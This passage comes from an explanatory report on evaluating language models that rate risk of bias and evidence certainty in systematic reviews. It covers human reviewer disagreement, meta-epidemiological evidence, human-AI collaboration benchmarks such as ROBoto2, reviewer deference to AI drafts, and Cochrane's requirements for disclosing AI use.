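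A model that misjudges the same 10 trials and gets everything else right would agree with each person on 90 trials, while a perfect model would agree on only 80. Keeping only the trials on which the people agree, as one of the ROBINS-I studies did, makes the problem worse, because the flawed model would then match all 80 remaining ratings and the perfect one would match 70.

Human errors seem to lean in one direction, at least in ratings of the blinding of outcome assessors. In *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors*, Barcot, Dosenovic and colleagues compared 8,656 ratings from 575 Cochrane reviews with the reviewers' written reasons and with Cochrane's instructions. They found that 1,909 (22%) did not follow from the reasons.

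| Cochrane authors' rating | Number | Should have been low | Should have been unclear | Should have been high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,374 | 2,087 | 1,241 | 46 |
| Unclear | 3,603 | 157 | 3,220 | 226 |
| High | 1,679 | 22 | 217 | 1,440 |

If "unclear" counts as the middle level, 1,513 of the 1,909 incorrect ratings (79%) were too lenient. On these ratings, an equally lenient model would agree with the reviewers more often than one that followed the instructions. But Barcot and colleagues worked from the reviewers' comments, not the trial reports, so some of the "low" ratings may be correct for reasons the reviewers didn't write down.

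### Do trials with poor ratings report larger effects?

If a rating detects bias, poorly rated trials should report different results from well-rated trials of the same treatment. Researchers test this across many meta-analyses using the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. They divide the odds ratio from the poorly rated trials by the one from the well-rated trials. If well-rated trials give an odds ratio of 0.80 and poorly rated ones 0.70, the result is 0.875, so the poorly rated trials exaggerate the benefit by 12.5% relative to the well-rated ones.

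Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995, *Empirical evidence of bias*) did this for 250 trials in pregnancy and childbirth. BRANDO (Savović, Jones and colleagues, 2012, *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*) combined the data from seven such studies. ROBES (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*) used the ratings that Cochrane authors had published in their reviews. MetaBLIND (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*) focused on blinding.

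| Average exaggeration of benefit | Trials | Sequence generation | Allocation concealment | Double blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | 250 | – | 41% if inadequate, 30% if unclear | 17% |
| BRANDO | 1,973 | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| ROBES | 2,443 | 9% | 8% | 13%* |
| MetaBLIND | 1,153 | – | About 10% | None found |

*ROBES used RoB 1's item on blinding, not the label "double-blind".

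ROBES is the most relevant to language models because most model studies also use published Cochrane ratings as their reference standard. Reviewers apply the tool inconsistently, yet their ratings still carry some information about bias, though how much is uncertain. Trials with one flaw often have others, and the 9% for sequence generation fell to 5%, with an interval that includes no effect, once the ROBES researchers adjusted for the other items. Cochrane reviewers had also usually seen a trial's results before they rated it. Some may have looked harder for flaws when the benefit was suspiciously large, which alone would link poor ratings to larger benefits.

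The bias also varies widely between trials. For subjective outcomes, such as pain, BRANDO found that trials without double blinding exaggerated benefits by 22% on average. But its estimate of the variation implies that the ratio for a single trial could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4, which would mean a greatly exaggerated benefit, to about 1.6, which would mean an understated one. A rating of "high" risk of bias can therefore be reasonable even for a trial whose result happens to be accurate.

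### The conflicting evidence on blinding

Moustgaard and colleagues expected to confirm that blinding matters. They determined separately whether patients, carers and outcome assessors knew which treatment was given, and wrote to trialists when the publications were unclear. The ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.61 to 1.34) for patients who reported their own outcomes and 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) for assessors of subjective outcomes.

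The first interval is wide enough to be consistent with both a large bias and no bias. Imprecision is a weaker explanation for the result on double blinding, because its interval of 0.90 to 1.13 excludes the 0.87 that BRANDO and ROBES found. Other differences between trials may have hidden an effect. For instance, unblinded trials may more often take place in ordinary care, where treatments tend to work less well. Review authors may also be more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when their results look similar.

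Comparing assessors within the same trial avoids most of these problems. In 51 trials, blinded and unblinded assessors both judged the outcome, and for subjective outcomes the unblinded ones exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Few trials use both kinds of assessor, so the figure may not apply widely, but it is strong evidence that the bias exists in some settings. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that reviewers keep considering blinding.

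Lack of blinding may also distort estimates of harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compares trials with and without blinded participants in 20 meta-analyses. The odds ratio for harm was 32% lower in the trials without blinding. MetaBLIND's figure for harms was similar, although its interval barely included no difference.

The review *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* finds consistent links between effect estimates and sequence generation, allocation concealment and double blinding, but too little research on other parts of RoB 2, including missing outcome data. So when a model and a reviewer disagree about missing data, trial results can't yet help to decide which is right.

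### Testing the overall rating

The studies above mostly test single items. *Risk of bias versus quality assessment of randomised controlled trials* (Hartling, Ospina and colleagues, 2009) tested the overall rating from Cochrane's first tool on 163 trials in children. It measured each trial's effect in standard deviations.

| Overall risk of bias | Trials | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
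|---|---|---|---|
| High | 61 | 0.52 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Unclear | 96 | 0.52 | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| Low | 6 | 0.23 | −0.16 to 0.62 |

The pattern fits the idea that trials at higher risk of bias exaggerate treatment effects, but only six trials were at low risk, and their interval includes zero and 0.52. The trials also covered different diseases and treatments, so the six may have tested less effective treatments. In the 2012 study of 154 trials, Hartling's team found no significant difference in effects between the rating levels, but only one of those trials was at low risk overall, so the study was unlikely to detect a difference even if one existed.

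These results show that "high" and "unclear" trials can have the same average effect, but they neither confirm nor refute the overall rating. A model that confuses those two levels agrees less with human reviewers, but on this evidence it may lose little information about bias.

### Do GRADE ratings predict later evidence?

A high certainty rating implies that new studies will not change the estimate much. Researchers can check this by waiting for new studies, or by grading the earlier studies in an existing review and comparing the estimates with later results. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) used the second method in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*. They took 37 Cochrane reports with high-certainty outcomes, put the studies in order of publication, and prepared 160 documents, each with only part of the evidence. Professional reviewers graded the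 documents with a version of GRADE, and the researchers checked whether the estimates stayed stable as later studies appeared.

Of the 17 estimates with a high grade, 71% to 76% stayed stable, depending on the definition. Users and producers of reviews had expected at least 86%. Of the 24 with the lowest grade, 54% stayed stable by the strictest definition, although they had expected no more than 33%. The C index, which is the chance that a stable estimate had a better grade than one that changed (counting ties as half), was between 0.56 and 0.58. Guessing would give 0.50.

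The choice of reports partly explains this weak result. Gartlehner and colleagues used only questions for which Cochrane authors had eventually rated the evidence high. Early evidence on such questions may be unusually likely to hold up, which would make low grades look too strict. The researchers also used GRADE ratings to help define the endpoint against which they tested GRADE.

In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024) compared 150 Cochrane reviews, whatever their rating, with later updates of the same reviews.

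| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High certainty is distinct from the other three levels, which are hard to tell apart. Some of the stability of high-certainty evidence is automatic, because an update includes the old trials and adding a few new ones changes a large body of evidence less. Still, the result suggests that errors at the top of the scale matter most. A model that rates moderate evidence as high would mislead readers more than one that confuses "low" with "very low", although both errors lower plain agreement equally.

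A stable estimate can also be wrong. If every trial of a treatment is unblinded and exaggerates its benefit by 20%, further trials of the same kind will repeat the exaggerated figure. Later evidence can therefore test whether a rating predicts changes in the estimate, but it can reveal bias only if the later trials are less biased.

### Checking the facts

Some signalling questions can be answered by looking in the article, such as whether it states that a computer generated the random list. A checker with the right passage can mark a model's answer to these questions without knowing how other reviewers rated the trial. This is the most direct test of whether a model reads accurately, and it would catch errors that people and models share.

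Checking an answer against the article covers only part of the appraisal. An answer can match the article and still be wrong about the trial, as happened with the cancer trials with unreported allocation concealment. Reviewers also often have to judge whether participants *probably* dropped out because they felt worse. That judgment often decides the rating, and it can't be settled by pointing to a passage in the article.

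### Is the human standard too weak to condemn a model?

Rose's and Nyrhi's teams both respond to models' low scores by pointing out that people barely agree with each other either. This argument would hold in the invented example, where even a perfect model matched only 80% of one person's ratings. When two human teams agree no more than chance predicts, as Armijo-Olivo's panel and the Cochrane authors did on overall ratings, a model's low agreement with either team is almost no evidence against the model.

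But reviewers' errors usually weaken the evidence from agreement without removing it. If errors are independent, a model that agrees with the 80% accurate reviewer on 62% of trials must be right on 70%, and one that agrees on 50% is no better than chance. Differences between models shrink to 60% of their true size, so a study needs nearly three times as many trials to detect them. Reviewers also agree with each other fairly well on some items, such as sequence generation, and a model that often disagrees with them there has probably made mistakes. Checking individual cases can also provide evidence against a model. Eisele-Metzger's team reread disputed trials and never sided with Claude 2.

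Poor agreement between human reviewers gives nobody a reason to trust the model. If two people rated trials by tossing coins, a third coin would match them as often as they matched each other, and "human-level agreement" would mean nothing. ROBES gives at least some support to Cochrane authors' ratings, but that support doesn't extend to a model that agrees with them about half the time, because the ratings on which it differs might be the informative ones.

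The two positions are compatible. When human reviewers disagree with each other on a domain, a low agreement score does not show whether the model appraises that domain well or badly, and more studies of agreement will not show it either.

### A study that could decide

What would help is to find out who is right when a model and people disagree. Researchers could do this in four steps:

1. Collect trials from several hundred meta-analyses that already have published Cochrane ratings.
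2. Have a model rate the same trials with the effect estimates removed, so that a large benefit cannot influence the rating.
3. Within each meta-analysis, compare the results of trials that both flagged, that only the model flagged, that only the reviewers flagged and that neither flagged.
4. Have people who do not know where each answer came from check a random sample of factual answers against the trial reports and protocols. The sample should include answers on which model and reviewers agree, because shared mistakes appear only there.

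| Flagged only by the model | Flagged only by reviewers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated effects | Similar to unflagged trials | The model finds bias that reviewers miss |
| Similar to unflagged trials | Exaggerated effects | The model raises false alarms and misses real problems |
| Exaggerated effects | Exaggerated effects | Each finds something the other misses |
| Similar to unflagged trials | Similar to unflagged trials | The disputed ratings carry little information about bias |

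The study would have to be large. If a quarter of the trials were in dispute, a sample the size of ROBES would give a margin of error about twice as wide as in ROBES, too wide to tell a 10% exaggeration from none. Using published human ratings would keep the cost down, but researchers would have to repeat the analysis on trials newer than the model's training data, in case results in that data had influenced its ratings of older trials.

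A smaller test could use the 51 trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors, where the difference between the two sets of results directly measures the bias from unblinded assessment. Reviewers and models would read each trial's report without those results and predict where the bias was largest. The test would cover only one domain, and with so few trials it could detect only a large difference between reviewers and models. But it would compare both with a measured bias instead of with each other.

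## What happens when reviewers and models share the work?

A second opinion from a model can expose a reviewer's mistakes, but only where the two disagree. In one benchmark, ratings on which a person and a model agreed were up to 96% accurate, compared with 89% for the person alone. About a third of the ratings went to a second person. When reviewers start from a model's draft, the main risk is that they accept its mistakes. A randomised trial of RobotReviewer, the older machine-learning tool, found no clear loss of accuracy or saving of time when reviewers worked this way.

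### Four ways to divide the work

The arrangements differ mainly in what the person sees before making a judgement.

| Arrangement | Errors it catches | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts and a person checks | Draft answers that the article plainly contradicts | Plausible wrong answers that the person accepts |
| The model is the second reviewer | Slips and judgements on which the two differ | Mistakes that both make |
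| The model sorts trials for closer reading | Mistakes about the trials it flags | Flawed trials that it passes as sound |
| The model only finds supporting text | Passages the person would have overlooked | Passages the model misses, and all errors of judgement |

### The model as second reviewer

Review teams normally have two people rate each study independently and then resolve any disagreements. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, by Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, examined what would happen if a model replaced the second person. The researchers used existing ratings of 112 systematic reviews and 56 randomised trials. Two people had rated each paper and agreed on a final rating, which served as the reference standard.

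Five models from 2023 and 2024 then rated the same papers. They rated the systematic reviews with AMSTAR and PRISMA, a 27-item checklist of what such a review should report. They rated the trials with PRECIS-2, which has nine items on how closely a trial resembles ordinary care. The researchers accepted a rating if the model and one of the people agreed on it, and otherwise left it to the second person. The table shows the results for GPT-4 and for the most successful pairing that the paper highlights.

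| Tool | Person alone | With GPT-4 | Highlighted pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 89%, 25% deferred | 96%, 35% deferred (Claude 2) |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 91%, 27% deferred | 95%, 30% deferred (Claude 3 Opus) |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 80%, 76% deferred | 86%, 71% deferred (GPT-3.5) |

The accuracy figures for the pairings cover only the ratings that the researchers did not defer. To see why these are more accurate, suppose that a person is right with probability a and a model with probability b, that there are two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

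a × b / [a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)]

With the PRISMA accuracies for the person (89%) and Claude 2 (70%), this gives an expected accuracy of 95%, with 34% of ratings deferred. The observed figures were 96% and 35%. A fairly weak model can therefore be a useful second reviewer, because it rarely makes the same mistake as the person.

Deferral gathers mistakes into a smaller set of cases for the second person to check, but it does not correct them. The published counts show how well each pairing gathered its mistakes into that set.

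| Pairing | Ratings deferred | Person's mistakes among the deferred ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PRISMA, Claude 2 | 35% | 251 of 338 (74%) |
| PRISMA, GPT-4 | 25% | At most 99 of 338 (29%) |
| AMSTAR, Claude 2 | 39% | 86 of 136 (63%) |
| PRECIS-2, Claude 2 | 75% | 100 of 125 (80%) |

If the researchers had deferred ratings at random, the two percentages in each row would be about equal. They are nearly equal for PRECIS-2, where Claude 2 agreed with the reference standard no more than chance would predict. They are also close for GPT-4 on PRISMA, although GPT-4 alone was about as accurate as Claude 2 (69% and 70%). GPT-4 made the same mistake as the person on at least 239 ratings, and Claude 2 on 87. A team choosing a model as a second reviewer therefore needs to know how often the model makes the same mistakes as the team, which can't be learned from its accuracy alone.

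These results probably look somewhat better than they should, because the person in each pairing had also helped to set the final ratings. An outsider would have matched those ratings less often. The saving of work is hypothetical because nobody carried out a review this way. Woelfle and colleagues point out that the second person may have to read most of the paper anyway to judge the deferred items.

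### Sorting trials and finding text

A team could instead let a model decide which trials need close reading. This saves the most time on trials that the model passes, but its mistakes on those trials also do the most damage. In the study by Gandhi's team, for example, reviewers who closely read only the trials that o3 rated high-risk would have missed 6 of the 11 trials that the panel rated high-risk.

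Accepting a rating only when several models agree reduces errors but leaves more for reviewers to decide. Woelfle and colleagues combined nine sets of ratings from their five models. On PRISMA, all nine sets agreed on 26% of ratings, and 88% of those were correct. On PRECIS-2, they agreed on 12%, and 79% of those were correct.

Asking a model only for relevant passages leaves every judgement to the reviewer, but the search can miss the passage that matters. In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested a search program that ranks a trial report's paragraphs by how closely they match each RoB 2 question. It ranked the passage a human expert had chosen in the top three only 46% of the time, and in the top ten 68%. These figures somewhat understate the program's usefulness, because the experts marked at most one passage per question and others may have served equally well.

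People also disagree about which text is relevant. *RoBuster* (Dhrangadhariya, Hilfiker and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 41 physiotherapy and rehabilitation trials in which experts marked the text relevant to each of 22 RoB 2 questions. Agreement between two experts ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the question. Illustrated instructions raised agreement by more than 17 percentage points, but subjective questions and those for which trial reports gave no information remained difficult. GPT-3.5 had trouble with the same kinds of question.

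Invented quotations were a smaller problem in Woelfle's benchmark, where the median quotation was 99% similar to the source text. The prompt asked for at least one quotation for each of the 27 PRISMA items, but the models typically supplied only 14 in total. Some models also quoted the instructions instead of the paper.

### Do people defer too much to a draft?

A reviewer who sees a suggested rating first may look for reasons to accept it. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019), 41 volunteers each rated four trial reports on four RoB 1 items. For two of the reports, chosen at random, the volunteers started with suggested ratings and highlighted text from RobotReviewer.

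Assistance made the volunteers 25% faster (95% confidence interval 8% to 38%) after adjustment for differences between people. The unadjusted averages differed less, at 755 seconds with assistance and 824 without. The volunteers left 91% of the suggested ratings unchanged. Bertizzolo's team found only 67% to 81% agreement between Cochrane teams on the same four items, so the volunteers could have been deferring to RobotReviewer. But they chose between only two levels of risk, which makes agreement easier, and RobotReviewer may have been right most of the time.

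The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose each rating has two possible answers, and a reviewer working alone gets 90% right while a model gets 70% right, with independent errors. The reviewer accepts some of the model's draft ratings without checking them and rates the other trials as usual.

| Drafts accepted without checking | Drafts left unchanged | Final ratings that are right |
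|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% |
| Half | 83% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 92% | 75% |

As the reviewer defers more to the model, the model appears better but the final ratings get worse. The example leaves out the benefits of a draft, such as pointing the reviewer to an overlooked passage. Researchers could measure deference by putting known errors into a random share of the drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct.

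*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments*, a 2022 trial, measured accuracy during real reviews. For each study, the trial randomly assigned one of a team's two reviewers a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in, while the other reviewer started from a blank form. Seven of the 15 teams completed the trial, covering 145 studies.

| | With assistance | Without | Difference |
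|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate ratings | 88.8% | 90.2% | −1.4 points (−9.3 to 6.5) |
| Time per assessment | – | – | 1.4 minutes saved (5.2 saved to 2.4 lost) |

This met the trial's standard for showing that assistance was not unacceptably worse, but the interval still includes a loss of 9 percentage points. The trial also kept one independent human opinion on every study, so it provides little evidence about teams in which both reviewers start from the same draft. It is also unclear whether the result applies to language models, which write a fluent argument for each rating. Reviewers may find such an argument harder to resist than highlighted text.

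### ROBoto2 and its 521 trial reports

ROBoto2 is a free web tool that uses a language model to draft RoB 2 assessments. For each signalling question, it retrieves three paragraphs, which the model uses to answer the question and explain its answer. The reviewer can change the answer, the explanation or the choice of paragraphs. Ordinary software then applies the RoB 2 rules, which avoids the mistakes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made at this step in Huang's study.

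Chintalapati and colleagues released a dataset of 521 reports of trials in children. Five experts rated 245 of the reports by hand. In early 2024, two of the experts rated the other 276 with ROBoto2, which then used GPT-3.5. The researchers then tested four models on the manually rated reports. The table shows each model's F1 score over all signalling questions, which here should equal the share of its answers that match the experts'.

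| Model | Three paragraphs | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.71 |

These overall scores are hard to interpret because most are lower than the same model's lowest domain score, which should be impossible if both come from the same counts. The stronger models typically erred by answering "no information" too often, which can make a rating too strict.

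The experts who used ROBoto2 replaced 42% of GPT-3.5's answers and kept 58%. That is close to the 55% that GPT-3.5 got right on the manually rated reports, which is roughly what one would expect if the experts judged each answer for themselves. However, the 58% and 55% figures come from different trials.

On its own, GPT-3.5 would have rated 101 of the 276 trials as having a high risk of bias, while the experts using ROBoto2 gave that rating to 47, or 17%. The dataset's totals imply that the experts working by hand rated 109 of 245 trials high, or 44%. Deferring to a strict model would have raised the assisted experts' percentage, so deference can't explain the gap. The two assisted experts may have been more lenient than the others, or their trials may have been better. The totals may also contain errors, since one row of the published table adds up to more than the dataset's 521 trials.

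The experts did not agree closely when they shared a draft either. When two of them used ROBoto2 independently on 20 reports, κ for the signalling questions was 0.40. One was generally stricter than the other, and they resolved all their differences in a meeting.

The experts edited 1,930 answers but 1,308 explanations, so in at least 622 cases they changed the answer and kept the model's explanation. This does no harm if they only changed "yes" to "probably yes", but a larger change could leave an explanation that supports a different answer from the one recorded.

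Chintalapati and colleagues did not measure how much the drafts influenced the experts or whether the tool saved time, but the experts reported saving time and using it to find better evidence for their answers.

### Four AI drafts in a published review

In one example of current practice, the 2026 review *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* gave the same prompt and the full text of six trials to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Microsoft Copilot.

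The four systems' drafts may not be independent. Copilot was based on GPT-5, Anthropic makes both Claude models, and systems from one developer may share mistakes. Opus 4.5 also merged the drafts, including its own. Without figures on how often the systems agreed with each other or with people, a reader can't tell whether the drafts added anything that one model or one careful reader would have missed.

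The role of the human reviewers is also unclear. According to the abstract, the authors validated assessments that the AI tools had made first. According to the methods section, two authors completed their own assessments before they saw the AI output, but the same section describes the AI results as "comprehensive drafts". The two authors agreed on 97% of the domain ratings and on the overall rating for all six trials. This is agreement between independent reviewers if they made their ratings before seeing the drafts, but otherwise it may partly reflect the drafts they shared.

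The review treats the lack of statistical correction for multiple tests as the main source of bias in the selection of the reported result. Running many tests does produce more false positives, but this RoB 2 domain is about how the trialists picked the result they reported. If the models and the reviewers all misread the domain in the same way, comparing their answers will not reveal the mistake.

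### What Cochrane and its partners require

Cochrane and three other organisations that publish systematic reviews (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint position statement in October 2025, with Flemyng (2025) as first author. It supports the aims of RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. People who write reviews for these organisations must meet four main requirements:

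- They remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI.
- They have to show that AI will not compromise the review's methods or integrity.
- They keep the use of AI under human oversight.
- They report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, which explicitly includes risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings.

The report should give each tool's name, version and date of use, and explain what the tool did and how the team validated it. It should also cover limitations, conflicts of interest and any checks of the output. Teams should publish prompts and outputs where practical, and their protocol should describe how they plan to use each tool.

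RAISE's current advice for all tools based on language models is to "proceed with mitigations" (Flemyng, 2026, *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*). A team must either have people verify the output or test the tool within its own review. A team has reason to reject a tool if it lacks relevant validation or if claims about its performance rest only on the developer's own studies.

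There is no agreed standard for how accurate a tool needs to be. Cochrane's CESAR project is testing AI tools in about 15 review updates and has set limits for two tasks. For instance, it will stop using a data extraction tool if more than 3% of the output contains major errors. The published limits do not cover risk of bias.

*Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports an expected accuracy of 90% for risk-of-bias assessment with AI, based on a 2025 survey with 92 respondents. The questions confused some respondents. The figure would also be hard to apply, because two Cochrane teams often agree on fewer than 90% of ratings.

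Readers can learn from a disclosure that a team used AI, but not whether AI made the review better or worse. Jay, Morgan and colleagues (2026) plan to compare reviews that report using AI with matched reviews that do not in *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, and to publish the results in mid-2027. Their main measure is an AMSTAR 2 score, which would not reflect a wrong risk-of-bias rating in a review that did everything else properly.

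### From one wrong rating to a recommendation

According to the position statement, teams should consider how much error they can tolerate before it affects a review's conclusions. In the stroke example from the discussion of GRADE, a single wrong rating can affect them. Suppose a model wrongly rates one of the three high-risk trials as low-risk, that trial has 30% of the total weight, and the reviewer accepts the draft. The team follows Core GRADE, uses only the low-risk trials, and considers any reduction in strokes important.

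| | Correct rating (high) | Wrong rating (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the main analysis | 5 | 6 |
| Strokes per 1,000 people | 16 fewer | 19 fewer |
| 95% confidence interval | 32 fewer to 4 more | 32 fewer to 4 fewer |
| Imprecision | Down one level | No change |
| Certainty of evidence | Moderate | High |
| Possible recommendation | Weak, for the drug | Strong, for the drug |

The estimate hardly changes, but the interval no longer includes an increase in strokes. The guideline panel now has what looks like high-certainty evidence of a benefit, and may recommend the drug strongly if the harms are small. Its members can't detect the mistake from the summary unless they go back to the ratings of individual trials. A similar change can happen without a model. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* points out that the same data could lead to different recommendations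 when research groups rate the same trials differently.

Other wrong ratings have no effect on certainty. The vagus nerve review lowered the certainty for markers of inflammation because risk of bias, inconsistency and imprecision were all very serious. The last two alone would have lowered it to "very low", so even completely different risk-of-bias ratings would not have changed the result.

The authors rated the certainty of the safety evidence as low, taking off one level for risk of bias and one for imprecision. Without the concern about bias, it would have been moderate. A team that can't recheck every draft rating could therefore start with outcomes like this one, where a different judgement about bias would change the certainty that a guideline panel sees.
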